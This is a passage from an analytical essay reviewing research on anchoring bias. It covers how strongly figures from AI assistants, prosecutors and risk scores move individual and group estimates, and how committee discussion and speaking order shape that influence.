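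*Combined anchoring* (2021) supports the central claim from the courtroom. In its preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations both influenced the sentence, and their order made no difference. An earlier study by Englich and a colleague found, by contrast, that the prosecutor's demand lost its influence when the defence spoke first. The newer result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and its plan was public in advance. It suggests that an AI's figure can have an effect without coming first, as long as it comes before people decide. The data best fitted the explanation that each recommendation influenced different people. In a committee, some members might therefore follow the AI's number and others a colleague's, instead of everyone settling in between.

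There is weaker evidence that even a random number changes experienced judges' sentences. In the pooled legal studies, anchors that were irrelevant to the case or inadmissible had a clear effect (0.52 compared with no anchor, 0.72 between high and low anchors). But the experiments with openly random demands were small, and Bystranowski and colleagues call for researchers to repeat the original studies. Professionals were slightly less affected than lay people in both types of comparison, but the differences were too small to be reliable, so there is even less support for the idea that professionals are immune.

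There also seems to be no good way to identify the people in a group who resist anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* bases the conclusion in its title on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. A committee therefore can't pick a member with proven resistance to anchors to judge the AI's figure.

### Would an AI's figure have more influence?

An AI assistant has no obvious stake in a committee's budget, whereas a prosecutor is known to want a conviction and a seller a high price. If people discount a number because of the speaker's interests, they should discount an AI's number less and follow it more. This is an inference, and the court studies support it only weakly. If judges and jurors heavily discounted figures from the parties to a case, those figures should have less effect than irrelevant ones. The parties' figures had effects at least as large: 0.57 versus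 0.52 for irrelevant figures when compared with no anchor, and 1.08 versus 0.72 when high anchors were compared with low ones. The comparison is rough, since the studies differed in many other ways. But if people hardly discount a prosecutor's number, seeming neutral adds little to the effect of an AI's number.

An AI assistant's neutrality may matter more through its effect on emotion. An extreme offer makes the other side in a negotiation angry, and they may walk away from the deal, which discourages extreme offers. A committee has little reason to take offence at a cost estimate from its own assistant, so this limit is probably missing.

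An AI also tends to give reasons for its numbers, but one of Englich's experiments suggests that a number can influence people without much support from reasons. The prosecutor gave the same three moderately incriminating arguments whether the demand was high or low, and participants still gave higher sentences when the demand was higher. Giving the defence strong arguments instead of weak ones did not change the sentences, although participants could tell which arguments were strong. If that holds for AI, a figure would have a considerable effect even without reasons, and good reasons would add to it by making the figure seem more informative. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that less informative anchors had less influence.

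Reasons could also weaken a number's influence, because they give the group something to check. If the assistant lists the items behind its 100 thousand and has left out installation, a member who knows the business may notice. A prosecutor's demand of 34 months gives the judge no such list to check. Reasons probably make an AI's number more influential with people who can't judge them and, at least when the reasons are bad, less influential with people who can. In line with this, the same metastudy found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the question.

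The metastudy also found that people moved more toward an anchor when they had another mental task. This may make anchors stronger in meetings, where people follow the discussion, read the chat and prepare to speak, than they were for Englich's judges, who could read their files without distraction. But more extreme anchors had larger effects, and an AI's best estimate will usually be less extreme than a figure chosen by an experimenter or a litigant, so in most meetings the shift in dollars may be smaller than the experiments suggest.

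In court, the defendant can also respond with a second number. When a defendant made a counteroffer, the average effect of the main anchor, compared with no anchor, was 0.40 instead of 0.63. Comparisons between high and low anchors did not show this reduction, so the evidence is mixed. In a group discussion, an assistant's number is often the only one, unless a member has prepared another. On balance, these differences suggest that an AI's number would influence a person at least as much as a prosecutor's demand or a seller's offer, if the numbers were equally far from what the person would otherwise have said.

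## How far do individuals move toward a figure from an AI?

In recent experiments, people who worked alone and received a number from an AI moved, on average, roughly 40% to 65% of the way toward it. This evidence is closer to the budget committee's situation than the court and negotiation studies are, because the number came from an AI or was at least labeled as coming from one. But because the participants worked alone, the experiments can suggest how far each committee member's estimate would move before a discussion, but not how the discussion would change those estimates.

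### Measurements from 2026

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working image-recognition system that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

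Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |AI's figure − final|)

On average, experts moved 51% of the way from their first estimate toward the AI's figure. The average was 48% without the time limit and 54% with it. A regression predicting the second estimate gave a similar result, with coefficients of 0.44 for the AI's figure and 0.55 for the expert's first estimate. By comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite older research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice.

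Both numbers probably overstate the AI's influence. Experts rarely give the same estimate twice, and the formula counts any change as movement toward the AI. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the expert says 30% two weeks later. The expert has moved away from the AI, but the formula gives a weight of 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. The regression accounts for direction, but the experts looked at each image again, and the AI's figure reflects the same cells they saw. Their second estimates would therefore tend to agree with the AI's figures to some extent even if nobody had shown them those figures. The size of this effect is unknown because the study had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

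The increase under time pressure is also hard to interpret. Without the AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with unlimited time and 15.3 points with ten seconds. A less accurate estimate deserves less weight, so hurried experts had a good reason to rely on the AI more.

The AI reduced the average error to 11.7 points without the time limit and 12.2 points with it. The result looks worse on the practical question of whether a sample reaches the 25% threshold for a common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments, experts changed their estimates to agree with the AI about which side of that threshold the sample was on, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. An AI's cost estimate could have the same mixed effect on a committee with a spending limit, bringing most estimates closer to the truth but pushing some projects to the wrong side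 of the limit.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compared advice from AI with advice from people. As part of a university course assignment, 69 participants played a game in which they acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and made a final forecast. Each recommendation was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the recommended numbers in advance.

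Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weight of advice in two ways, which rank the sources in opposite orders.

| Label on the advice | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average of participants' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The pooled weight is the single weight that best fits all the forecasts together, and it depends mostly on cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. For example, if one person starts 10 units from the advice and moves 2 units toward it, while another starts 100 units away and moves 70, their individual weights are 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. The pooled weight is about 0.70 because the second person's case counts a hundred times as much. The gap between the two columns suggests that participants moved a larger share of the way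 when the advice was further from their first forecast, as people did in Jayles and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar quantities. Some of those distant first forecasts may have been careless.

In the experiment, people gave substantial weight to a number with an AI label, whichever measure is used. The results don't show that people trust an AI more or less than a human expert. The intervals overlap almost completely, and each source came with its own forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so differences between the tasks could explain differences between the sources. When participants saw recommendations from both AIs at once, the pooled weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own forecast.

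In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They did so in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it. So many people will form their view without an AI's figure if getting it takes effort. An assistant that posts its answer to a whole meeting removes that effort and also shows the figure to members who would never have asked for it.

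An AI can also move people without giving a number. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its answers.) Participants then saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an "AI Assistant" and could revise their probability. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, they moved an average of 7 percentage points toward the AI.

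Shifts varied widely around that average. Participants hardly moved when the AI confirmed a view they held firmly, and moved about 8 points when they leaned slightly against the AI's answer. They moved furthest when the AI contradicted a firm view, so being sure of an estimate does little to prevent a shift toward an AI that disagrees. Participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32% after the AI said "over".

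These moves differ from what probability theory implies. The AI said "over" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were under. An answer of "over" should therefore multiply a participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, if the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. Someone at 45% should go up to 69%, a move of 24 points, but participants in that range moved only about 8 points. Someone at 2.5% should go up to only 7%, but participants went up to 32%.

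The large moves may still have been sensible, because the calculation assumes that people's stated probabilities are accurate, and the participants were less reliable than their answers implied. Before seeing the AI's verdict, they were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI. Someone who is often wrong when nearly certain should move further than the calculated amount. The small moves by undecided participants are harder to justify. Even after seeing the AI's verdicts, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, but this made little difference to how far they moved.

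### Is following a wrong AI anchoring bias?

Before these measurements, researchers had debated whether people who follow an AI are anchored to it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that they are, and that more time would help people move away from a wrong answer. The AI in their experiments was a simple statistical model that predicted whether a student would pass or fail a course. It gave no numerical estimate to measure, so they treated agreement with the AI as the sign of anchoring.

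For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 47 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants practised on 15 students. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases so that this was true. In the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the 95% interval for the effect of each extra second only just excludes zero.

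The second experiment, with 479 participants, tested whether people would do better with extra time on the cases where the AI was least confident. This time participants had three pieces of information about each student that the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI. The others saw its predictions and had either the same time for every case, randomly varying time, or 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. In one version of this last arrangement, a label also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

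| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a confidence label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Wrong predictions from the AI made people do much worse, and extra time alone barely helped. The group with 25 seconds for these cases did about one point better than the group with 17.5 seconds. The confidence label seems to have helped more, although no group had the label without the extra time. These results weaken the first experiment's conclusion that time is what people need.

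Collins objects that none of this has to be anchoring bias. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases supported this. It was reasonable to believe that figure, and someone who does should usually follow the AI. To match the unaided group when the AI was wrong, participants would have had to ignore it completely in those cases, without knowing which cases those were. Collins also points out that participants with the AI did better than the unaided group when the AI was right, and that whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones. This is why overall accuracy barely differed between the groups.

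Rastogi and colleagues' own model shows how much the false accuracy claim matters. In the model, a person combines the odds from their own reading of a case with the odds implied by the AI's prediction, with the AI's odds raised to a power β. β is 1 for an unbiased person and above 1 for an anchored one. An AI that is right 85% of the time gives odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7, while one that is right 58% of the time gives odds of about 1.4. An unbiased participant who believed the researchers would use 5.7. Judged by the AI's true accuracy, that participant would seem to have a β of about 5, because 1.4 has to be raised to roughly the fifth power to reach 5.7. The experiments recorded only whether people agreed with the AI, so the results can't show whether a person was biased or simply trusted the instructions.

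Collins is right about these experiments. They show over-reliance in that people followed an AI when it was wrong, but they don't show that people gave its predictions more weight than their information justified. If anything, people who fully believed the 85% figure should have disagreed with the AI less often than these participants did.

Collins also claims more broadly that people usually move too little toward an AI. Collins cites a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. In one version, their changes did not affect accuracy on average, and in another they made the forecasts worse. Collins also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Kovach and colleagues' results also support the claim.

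This broader claim depends on the AI being more accurate than the person. That was true of the face photographs, but a committee often doesn't know whether it's true of a cost estimate for its own project. The claim is also about how much weight one person should give an AI's figure, and a group should give it less. Nor does the claim rule out anchoring, because an AI's figure can have some influence merely as a number, as Hütter and Fiedler's arbitrary numbers did, even if its total influence is too small.

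### Estimating before or after seeing the score

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that people who saw an AI's figure before forming a view ended up further from it than people who made their own estimate first. If the figure worked as an anchor, those who saw it first should have ended up closer to it.

Their 531 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, read short descriptions of real offenders from Pennsylvania. They estimated how likely each offender was to be arrested again within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They judged the first 14 offenders without help and learned the true outcome each time. For the next 25, they also received a statistical model's risk estimate. About half of the participants saw this estimate together with the description. The others answered first and could revise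 their answers after seeing it. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy.

Participants who answered first began an average of 18.8 percentage points away from the model's estimate and ended 13.3 points away. Those who saw the model's estimate from the start ended 16.1 points away. So the model did influence people who saw it immediately, but it closed only about 14% of the distance, compared with 29% for people who had already committed themselves to an answer. (Averaged over individual cases, and leaving out those where the person started within 5 points of the model, the second group's weight of advice was 0.37.)

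Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own answer felt free to accept the model's, whereas people who saw it from the start wanted to show that they weren't just copying. They also consider whether answering first made people trust the model more by letting them notice how often it agreed with them, but the two groups reported similar levels of trust. Attention is a simpler explanation. Participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment, so those who saw everything at once could easily overlook the model's estimate. For those who answered first, the estimate was the only new information when they were invited to revise. Participants' own reports fit this explanation. Those who answered first said that the model led them to revise their risk estimates in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the other group.

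Despite this difference, the yes-or-no predictions in both groups were right about 57.5% of the time and differed from the model's in 34.6% of cases. The model was right about 66% of the time.

In an earlier experiment on similar risk predictions, which Fogliato and colleagues describe briefly, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people performed better when they recorded an answer before seeing the model's. This isn't necessarily evidence for anchoring, because people using a model more accurate than they are can improve either by thinking more carefully for themselves or by following the model more closely. The results of the two experiments therefore conflict on whether answering first improves accuracy, but not necessarily on whether it makes people follow the model more.

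Differences in design may explain the disagreement. Experiments of this kind vary in how many cases people judge, how they are paid, how strictly their attention is checked and what feedback they get. Fogliato and colleagues' participants had 14 practice cases with feedback before they saw the model. They were also a highly selected group, since about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check. Only Fogliato and colleagues' result concerns how closely people followed the model, and one experiment cannot settle whether people follow an AI more or less when they record their own estimate first, which is also a common proposal for limiting the AI's influence.

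Experiments that measure the weight of advice, including those from 2026, may overstate how far a member moves if that member has written nothing down before the assistant answers. The measure requires a first estimate, and in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, asking for one roughly doubled how far people moved. However, people in that experiment saw a score in a survey and could skim past it, which is harder to do when an assistant has just said a number aloud in answer to the group's own question.

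### Judges and risk scores

Some courts give judges a risk score for each person who comes before them. These scores usually come from simple statistical formulas rather than modern AI, but they let researchers see how a professional responds to a computer's recommendation when the consequences are real.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system, uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The trial randomly selected the cases in which the judge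 received the ratings and recommendation.

The judge decided against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which eliminated roughly a sixth of the disagreement. The standard error was 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. The effect is small compared with the movement in the laboratory studies.

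Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody can observe what a person would have done if the judge had released them without bail. Random assignment gets round part of this problem, because the share of people who would offend after release should be about the same whether or not the judge saw the score. If fewer released people offended when the score was available, the judge must have required bail from more of those who would have offended. The same reasoning works for people who would not offend. Researchers can therefore calculate how the score changed the number of mistakes, even though they can't count them all. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also found that always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not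 have offended.

So the judge was right not to defer to the score, or at least lost nothing by it. Fogliato and colleagues mention several earlier studies of real courts in which such tools did not substantially improve judges' decisions. But even when a judge departs from a recommendation, the score may have changed the judge's view of the risk without changing the decision, because risk is only one of the things a judge considers.

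A score that predicts re-arrest has little bearing on the decision to imprison someone, which depends heavily on the seriousness of the crime. In Fogliato and colleagues' data from Pennsylvania, judges imprisoned 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of lesser drug offences, although the two groups had almost the same re-arrest rates, at 47% and 45%.

This distinction means the type of number matters for a committee. If the assistant puts the chance of a delay at 30%, members still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and their other concerns can outweigh it. If it estimates the cost at 100 thousand, a member who accepts the figure has almost decided the budget. The laboratory results are therefore probably a better guide than the Dane County trial to how members will respond to cost estimates. The judge in that trial decided alone, though researchers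 have also given such risk predictions to groups.

### Expertise, time and the size of the effect

More experienced people seem to move less toward an AI's figure, but they still move. Rosbach and colleagues divided their participants into four levels of experience, and the weight participants gave the AI's figure fell by about 0.06 with each level. The difference between people with less than 5 years in the field and people with more than 15 was therefore about 0.18, although the least experienced group had only two participants. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also moved slightly less. The experts as a group moved toward the AI's figure even when it was further from the truth than their own, but they moved less than when it was closer, which suggests they could tell good figures from bad ones to some extent.

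Experience may not lead to better decisions, because an experienced person who gives less weight to every figure from an AI will also benefit less from the accurate ones. The expertise useful to the committee is the ability to see what is wrong with a particular estimate, which these experiments hardly measure.

The evidence on time is weaker. The pathologists moved slightly more toward the AI's figure under a ten-second limit. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, participants disagreed with the AI more when they had more time, but in the second, extra time made almost no difference. All these comparisons involve seconds, whereas a committee may have half an hour. Its members, however, spend most of that time listening to one another and may never return to the figure.

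Across the experiments that measured it, the average weight people gave to a figure from an AI ranged from 0.37 to 0.65. At these averages, the committee member who first thought of $140,000 and then heard the assistant's figure of $100,000 would end up between $114,000 and $125,000. That shift could easily improve the estimate of a person deciding alone. In a committee of five, however, the best weight for an equally accurate and independent AI is only 1/6. Members who respond to the figure as they would alone give it about two to four times that weight, unless something in the discussion makes them move back.

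## Does talking it over correct an anchor or strengthen it?

Discussion can weaken an anchor, but in experiments with groups it did so mainly on factual questions. When groups estimated prices or probabilities, they followed the anchor about as closely as people working alone. The researchers supplied the anchors, and no AI took part. These experiments still resemble a committee meeting more than studies of individuals do, because the participants had to agree on an answer.

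Combining members' views can't by itself correct an anchor that all of them have heard. Without the assistant's figure of 100 thousand, the budget committee's members would have spent an average of 140 thousand, and hearing it lowered that average to 120 thousand. If they talk and settle on their average, the budget will be 120 thousand. Their individual errors partly cancel, so the group will usually be more accurate than a typical member, but the anchor has moved the group as far as it moved the average member. The group can resist the anchor better than its members do only if someone gives the others a reason to doubt the figure.

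*Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* reports an experiment in which people decided how much stock to order before they knew the demand. Participants worked alone or in groups of three and had several pieces of information they could use as anchors. Groups and individuals were equally inclined to anchor, but the groups made smaller errors. A committee with a good record of estimates may therefore be no harder to anchor than a person working alone.

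### Facts, prices and probabilities

Meub and Proeger (2017), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, compared anchoring in groups and individuals on questions about factual knowledge, probabilities and prices. On the factual questions, groups still anchored, but less than individuals did. On probabilities and prices, they anchored no less than individuals.

*Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), an outline of the 2014 working paper, reports that groups of three answered 15 questions, five of each kind, and could earn between 5 and 15 euros, depending partly on how well they did. Over all the questions, the anchoring index was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals. That gap is surprisingly large if groups had an advantage only on the factual questions, which were a third of the total. If the overall index is a simple average, the gap on those questions would have to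 be about 0.54. Groups probably also had a slight, statistically unreliable advantage on some of the other questions.

The split probably arises because a member who knows a fact can often convince the others. Someone who remembers last year's invoice can show it to the committee, but there is no such proof that the chance of a delay is 30%. This is a problem for meetings with an AI, because people mostly ask it for costs, probabilities and forecasts. A committee might still catch a wrong item in a cost estimate, such as the price of a machine it has bought before, but accept a total that is wrong for some other reason.

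In an older experiment, *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people saw a high or a low anchor and made decisions alone, then in a group, then alone again. The groups were susceptible to the anchor in much the same way as individuals. Yet discussion also moved members' choices further from the anchor than their first choices, and this shift persisted after the groups disbanded. Both findings can hold if the shift was small compared with the anchor's original effect. Part of the shift may also have come from considering the question a second time rather than from talking it over.

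Trust among members might also matter. In *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) asked students which classmates they trusted to be competent, and used the answers to sort 124 of them into groups of four. In some groups all the members trusted each other, in some the others trusted only one member, and in some nobody trusted anybody. Each group sat around a table and had nine minutes to answer six questions, such as what Apple's revenue was in 2015. Another 140 students worked alone.

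Palombi and colleagues' averages suggest that groups centred on one trusted member anchored less than individuals did, although they conclude the opposite. They converted every estimate into its percentile among the answers of people who had seen no anchor, so a score of 50 means the anchor had no effect. They define their index as the average distance from 50 in the direction of the anchor, so it can't exceed 50, but the published totals run from 51 to 59. These totals are close to the average of the low-anchor and high-anchor scores, which measures how high the estimates were, not how far the anchors moved them. On the question about Facebook's net worth, for example, groups with one trusted member scored 65 after the low anchor and 82 after the high one. The published index is 73, halfway between the two, but by the definition it should be about 8.

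The last column of the table recalculates the index from the published averages.

| Who answered | Score after low anchor | Score after high anchor | Published index | Recalculated index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28 | 74 | 51 | 23 |
| Groups in which all trust one another | 27 | 77 | 52 | 25 |
| Groups in which all trust one member | 40 | 76 | 59 | 18 |
| Groups without trust | 40 | 69 | 54 | 15 |

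With only ten or eleven groups of each type, I wouldn't conclude that trust makes anchoring worse either. The safer conclusion is that every type of group anchored. The questions were factual, but hardly any student could have known the answers. People who saw no anchor gave a median estimate of $30 million for Apple's revenue, when the true figure was over $200 billion. A factual question probably gives a group an advantage only if a member knows something useful.

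### When several numbers compete

A group usually has more than one number to consider, since members bring their own. Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, examined whether several anchors produce less bias than one, which earlier research had left open. Palombi and colleagues draw on this article for the idea that members' own preferences act as additional anchors, which may contradict the outside number and reduce its influence. They also draw on it for the idea that a group's anchoring reflects both its members' biases and how much influence each member has.

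Members' preferences can contradict the assistant's number only if they are at least partly independent of it, but a member who heard that number first has usually moved toward it already.

Experiments on individuals show that a second number can weaken the first one's effect but doesn't always cancel it. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, people who saw both a high and a low anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only one, but the anchor they saw first influenced them more. The experiment with German law students in *Combined anchoring* found no order effect, so an early number may have more influence only on some tasks.

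How extreme the first number is also matters. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* paired one anchor with a second, moderate anchor. When the first anchor was extreme, people relied so much more on the second that their estimates were less extreme than when the first was moderate. If this also holds in groups, a colleague's reasonable figure would protect a committee better against an absurd number from an AI than against a plausible but wrong one, which is the more common danger.

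### The anchor works before the discussion does

In three studies of group decisions, De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu (2018, *The anchoring-bias in groups*) found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. They then compared two explanations for this.

The first explanation is that the anchor quickly changes each member's preferences, and the group then combines preferences that have already moved. The second is that the anchor biases what members tell one another. After hearing a low cost estimate, for instance, they might mainly give reasons why the project will be cheap. De Wilde and colleagues found evidence for the early change in preferences but not for the biased exchange of information.

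A discussion can be fair and thorough and still end near the anchor. Suppose a member of the budget committee would have said 140 thousand, but hears the assistant's estimate of 100 thousand and now thinks 120 thousand is about right. That member may mention every relevant fact, including those that point to a higher cost, and still argue for 120 thousand. A chair who watches for one-sided arguments won't notice anything wrong. Most of the anchor's effect happened in the short time between the assistant's answer and the first comment, before any discussion could correct it.

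The result doesn't rule out biased exchange in every group, because failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one. It also applies best to a number that arrives before people have made up their minds. If the committee asks its assistant after half an hour of debate, members will already have preferences, and the figure may affect them differently, perhaps by giving one side an argument.

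Two conditions reduced anchoring in de Wilde and colleagues' studies. The first was process accountability, which means having to answer for how a decision was reached and not only for the decision itself. An earlier article, *Motivated information processing and group decision-making* (2007), suggests why this might help. It predicted that groups with a stronger motive to understand a problem would rely more on information and less on members' existing preferences. If an anchor works mainly through those preferences, it should affect such groups less. People who expect to explain their reasoning may also form their first impressions more carefully.

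The second condition was competition. Members who want different outcomes have more reason to question a number that doesn't suit them and less reason to split the difference. A committee whose members share a goal and want to avoid an argument is therefore probably more vulnerable to an AI's figure than one in which two departments are competing for money. Making a committee more competitive would be a risky remedy, though, since rivals may keep useful facts to themselves.

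Paying people for accuracy seems to be a weaker protection. Meub and Proeger's participants could earn more by answering well, but groups still anchored in their answers about prices and probabilities. Payment can't help much when people don't realise that a number has influenced them. When asked whether they had perceived an anchoring problem, people in groups answered no differently from individuals, according to the outline of the working paper.

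### Why the first speaker can count for more

Even if members formed independent views before the meeting, the order in which they speak could create an anchor. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) model this mathematically in *Anchoring in Deliberations*. Each member starts with a private estimate. Members then take turns announcing their current estimates, and after each announcement everyone else revises theirs. In the simplest version, members consider one another equally reliable, so each listener moves halfway to the speaker's number.

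Suppose three members privately favour 90, 140 and 190 thousand, and speak in that order. The table follows their estimates through the first round.

| | First speaker | Second speaker | Third speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 90 | 140 | 190 |
| After the first says 90 | 90 | 115 | 140 |
| After the second says 115 | 102.5 | 115 | 127.5 |
| After the third says 127.5 | 115 | 121.25 | 127.5 |

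Nobody hears the numbers 140 or 190. If the members keep taking turns in the same order, they agree on about 119 thousand, well below their original average of 140. If they had spoken in the opposite order, they would have agreed on about 161 thousand. The order alone changes the budget by about 43 thousand, even though the members start with the same knowledge and beliefs in both cases.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that in a group of equals, each speaker gets more weight in the final estimate than anyone who speaks later, so the first speaker always gets the most. Under the halfway rule, each speaker counts twice as much as the next. In a group of three, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In a group of five, the first speaker gets 16/31, or about 52%, and the last gets about 3%, compared with 20% each if the group averaged their original estimates. An AI whose figure opens the discussion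 would take the first speaker's place.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad describe the members in their model as rational within limits. Moving halfway to an equal's estimate is reasonable when that estimate is independent, but the second speaker's 115 isn't, because half of it comes from the first speaker. A listener who knew the rule could use 90 and 115 to work out the second speaker's original estimate of 140. The members in the model instead treat 115 as a new opinion and so count the first speaker twice. The bias therefore depends on members failing to undo this double counting, and doesn't require them to be careless or submissive. Few people could undo it in a real conversation, where nobody knows how far each colleague has moved.

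In computer simulations, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also let members differ in reliability and judge one another's reliability imperfectly. Members ignored colleagues who seemed far less reliable than themselves and gave more weight to those who seemed more reliable. The first speaker had an advantage even with a reliability of 0.6 when everyone else's was 0.9. The group was much less likely to finish closest to the most reliable member's original estimate when that member spoke in the middle or at the end rather than first. Finer judgments of reliability reduced the influence of an unreliable first speaker but did not remove it.

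*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, compares speaking order with other sources of influence in simulated groups. Members ranked three options and moved toward each ranking they heard. How far they moved depended on the speaker's social weight, a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random. After several rounds, majority votes between pairs of options gave the group's ranking. The researchers then measured how far this ranking was from each member's original one, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance.

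Speaking first brought the group's ranking 21.7 percentage points closer to the speaker's own, on average, while having the highest social weight brought it only 2.4 points closer. In groups of 51, the second speaker had a 10.5-point advantage over the last speaker, the third 4.8 and the fourth 1.5, and speaking order made no difference after that.

The effect of an opinion's popularity is harder to compare. If the share of members who agreed with the first speaker rose from none to all, the outcome moved 21.2 points closer to members' original rankings, about as much as the effect of speaking first. But that share typically varied by only 3.8 percentage points between the simulated groups, which would move the outcome by less than one point.

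These averages include many groups far larger than a committee. In groups of three, the member with the highest weight had the closest original ranking, or tied for it, in 63.6% of simulations, against 54% for the first speaker. In groups of seven, the highest-weight member's figure fell to 32.2%, below the first speaker's. So in a committee of five, a respected chair might matter about as much as whoever speaks first. A respected member who also speaks first has far more influence than the two separate effects would suggest, but a member with no weight gains nothing by speaking first.

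The large effect also depends on members being very willing to change their views. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues assumed people always give their own view at least as much weight as the speaker's, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 to 4.7 points, though it was still about five times the advantage of having the highest weight. The lower figure is probably more realistic, since people in experiments on advice usually give their original estimate about half the weight or more.

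Both models leave out the reasons people give for their views. Rafiee Rad and colleagues conjecture that the first reasons given would also have an advantage. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad looked for established empirical evidence that speaking order has this effect, but found only anecdotes and some hints in research on company boards. The models explain how an early number could gain influence during a discussion, but not how often it does.

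### Errors that everybody sees

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) directly tested whether an error does more harm when several group members see it. Salahshour and colleagues put 600 people into groups of four and asked each person to estimate a room's temperature in each of 25 rounds. Before every estimate, participants saw a thermometer that was always right, though they had been told it might not be. From the second round on, they also saw the other three members' estimates from the previous round.

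In one set of groups, members saw their colleagues' real estimates. In a second set, the computer changed each number separately for each person who saw it, by up to 5 units in either direction. If a member had answered 150, one colleague might see 147 and another 153. In a third set, the computer changed the number once, before anyone saw it, so all three colleagues saw the same number, such as 153.

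The researchers counted a group as clustered around a wrong value when its members' estimates lay within about 5 units of their average and that average was at least 5 units from the truth. Groups with shared errors were in this state for 21.7% of rounds, compared with 10.0% for groups whose errors differed from person to person (p = 0.016). About half of the groups in every condition clustered around a wrong value at some point, but groups with shared errors stayed there longer.

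Participants closed about half of the gap between their own estimate and their colleagues' average, whether the errors were shared or separate. But shared errors cancelled out less. Each of the four people in a group saw three numbers, so twelve independent errors entered the group in each round when the computer changed every number separately, and only four when it changed each number once for everyone. The average error therefore had three times the variance when errors were shared. It predicted where the group's estimate moved next with shared errors but not with separate ones, although the difference between the two conditions was only suggestive (p = 0.083).

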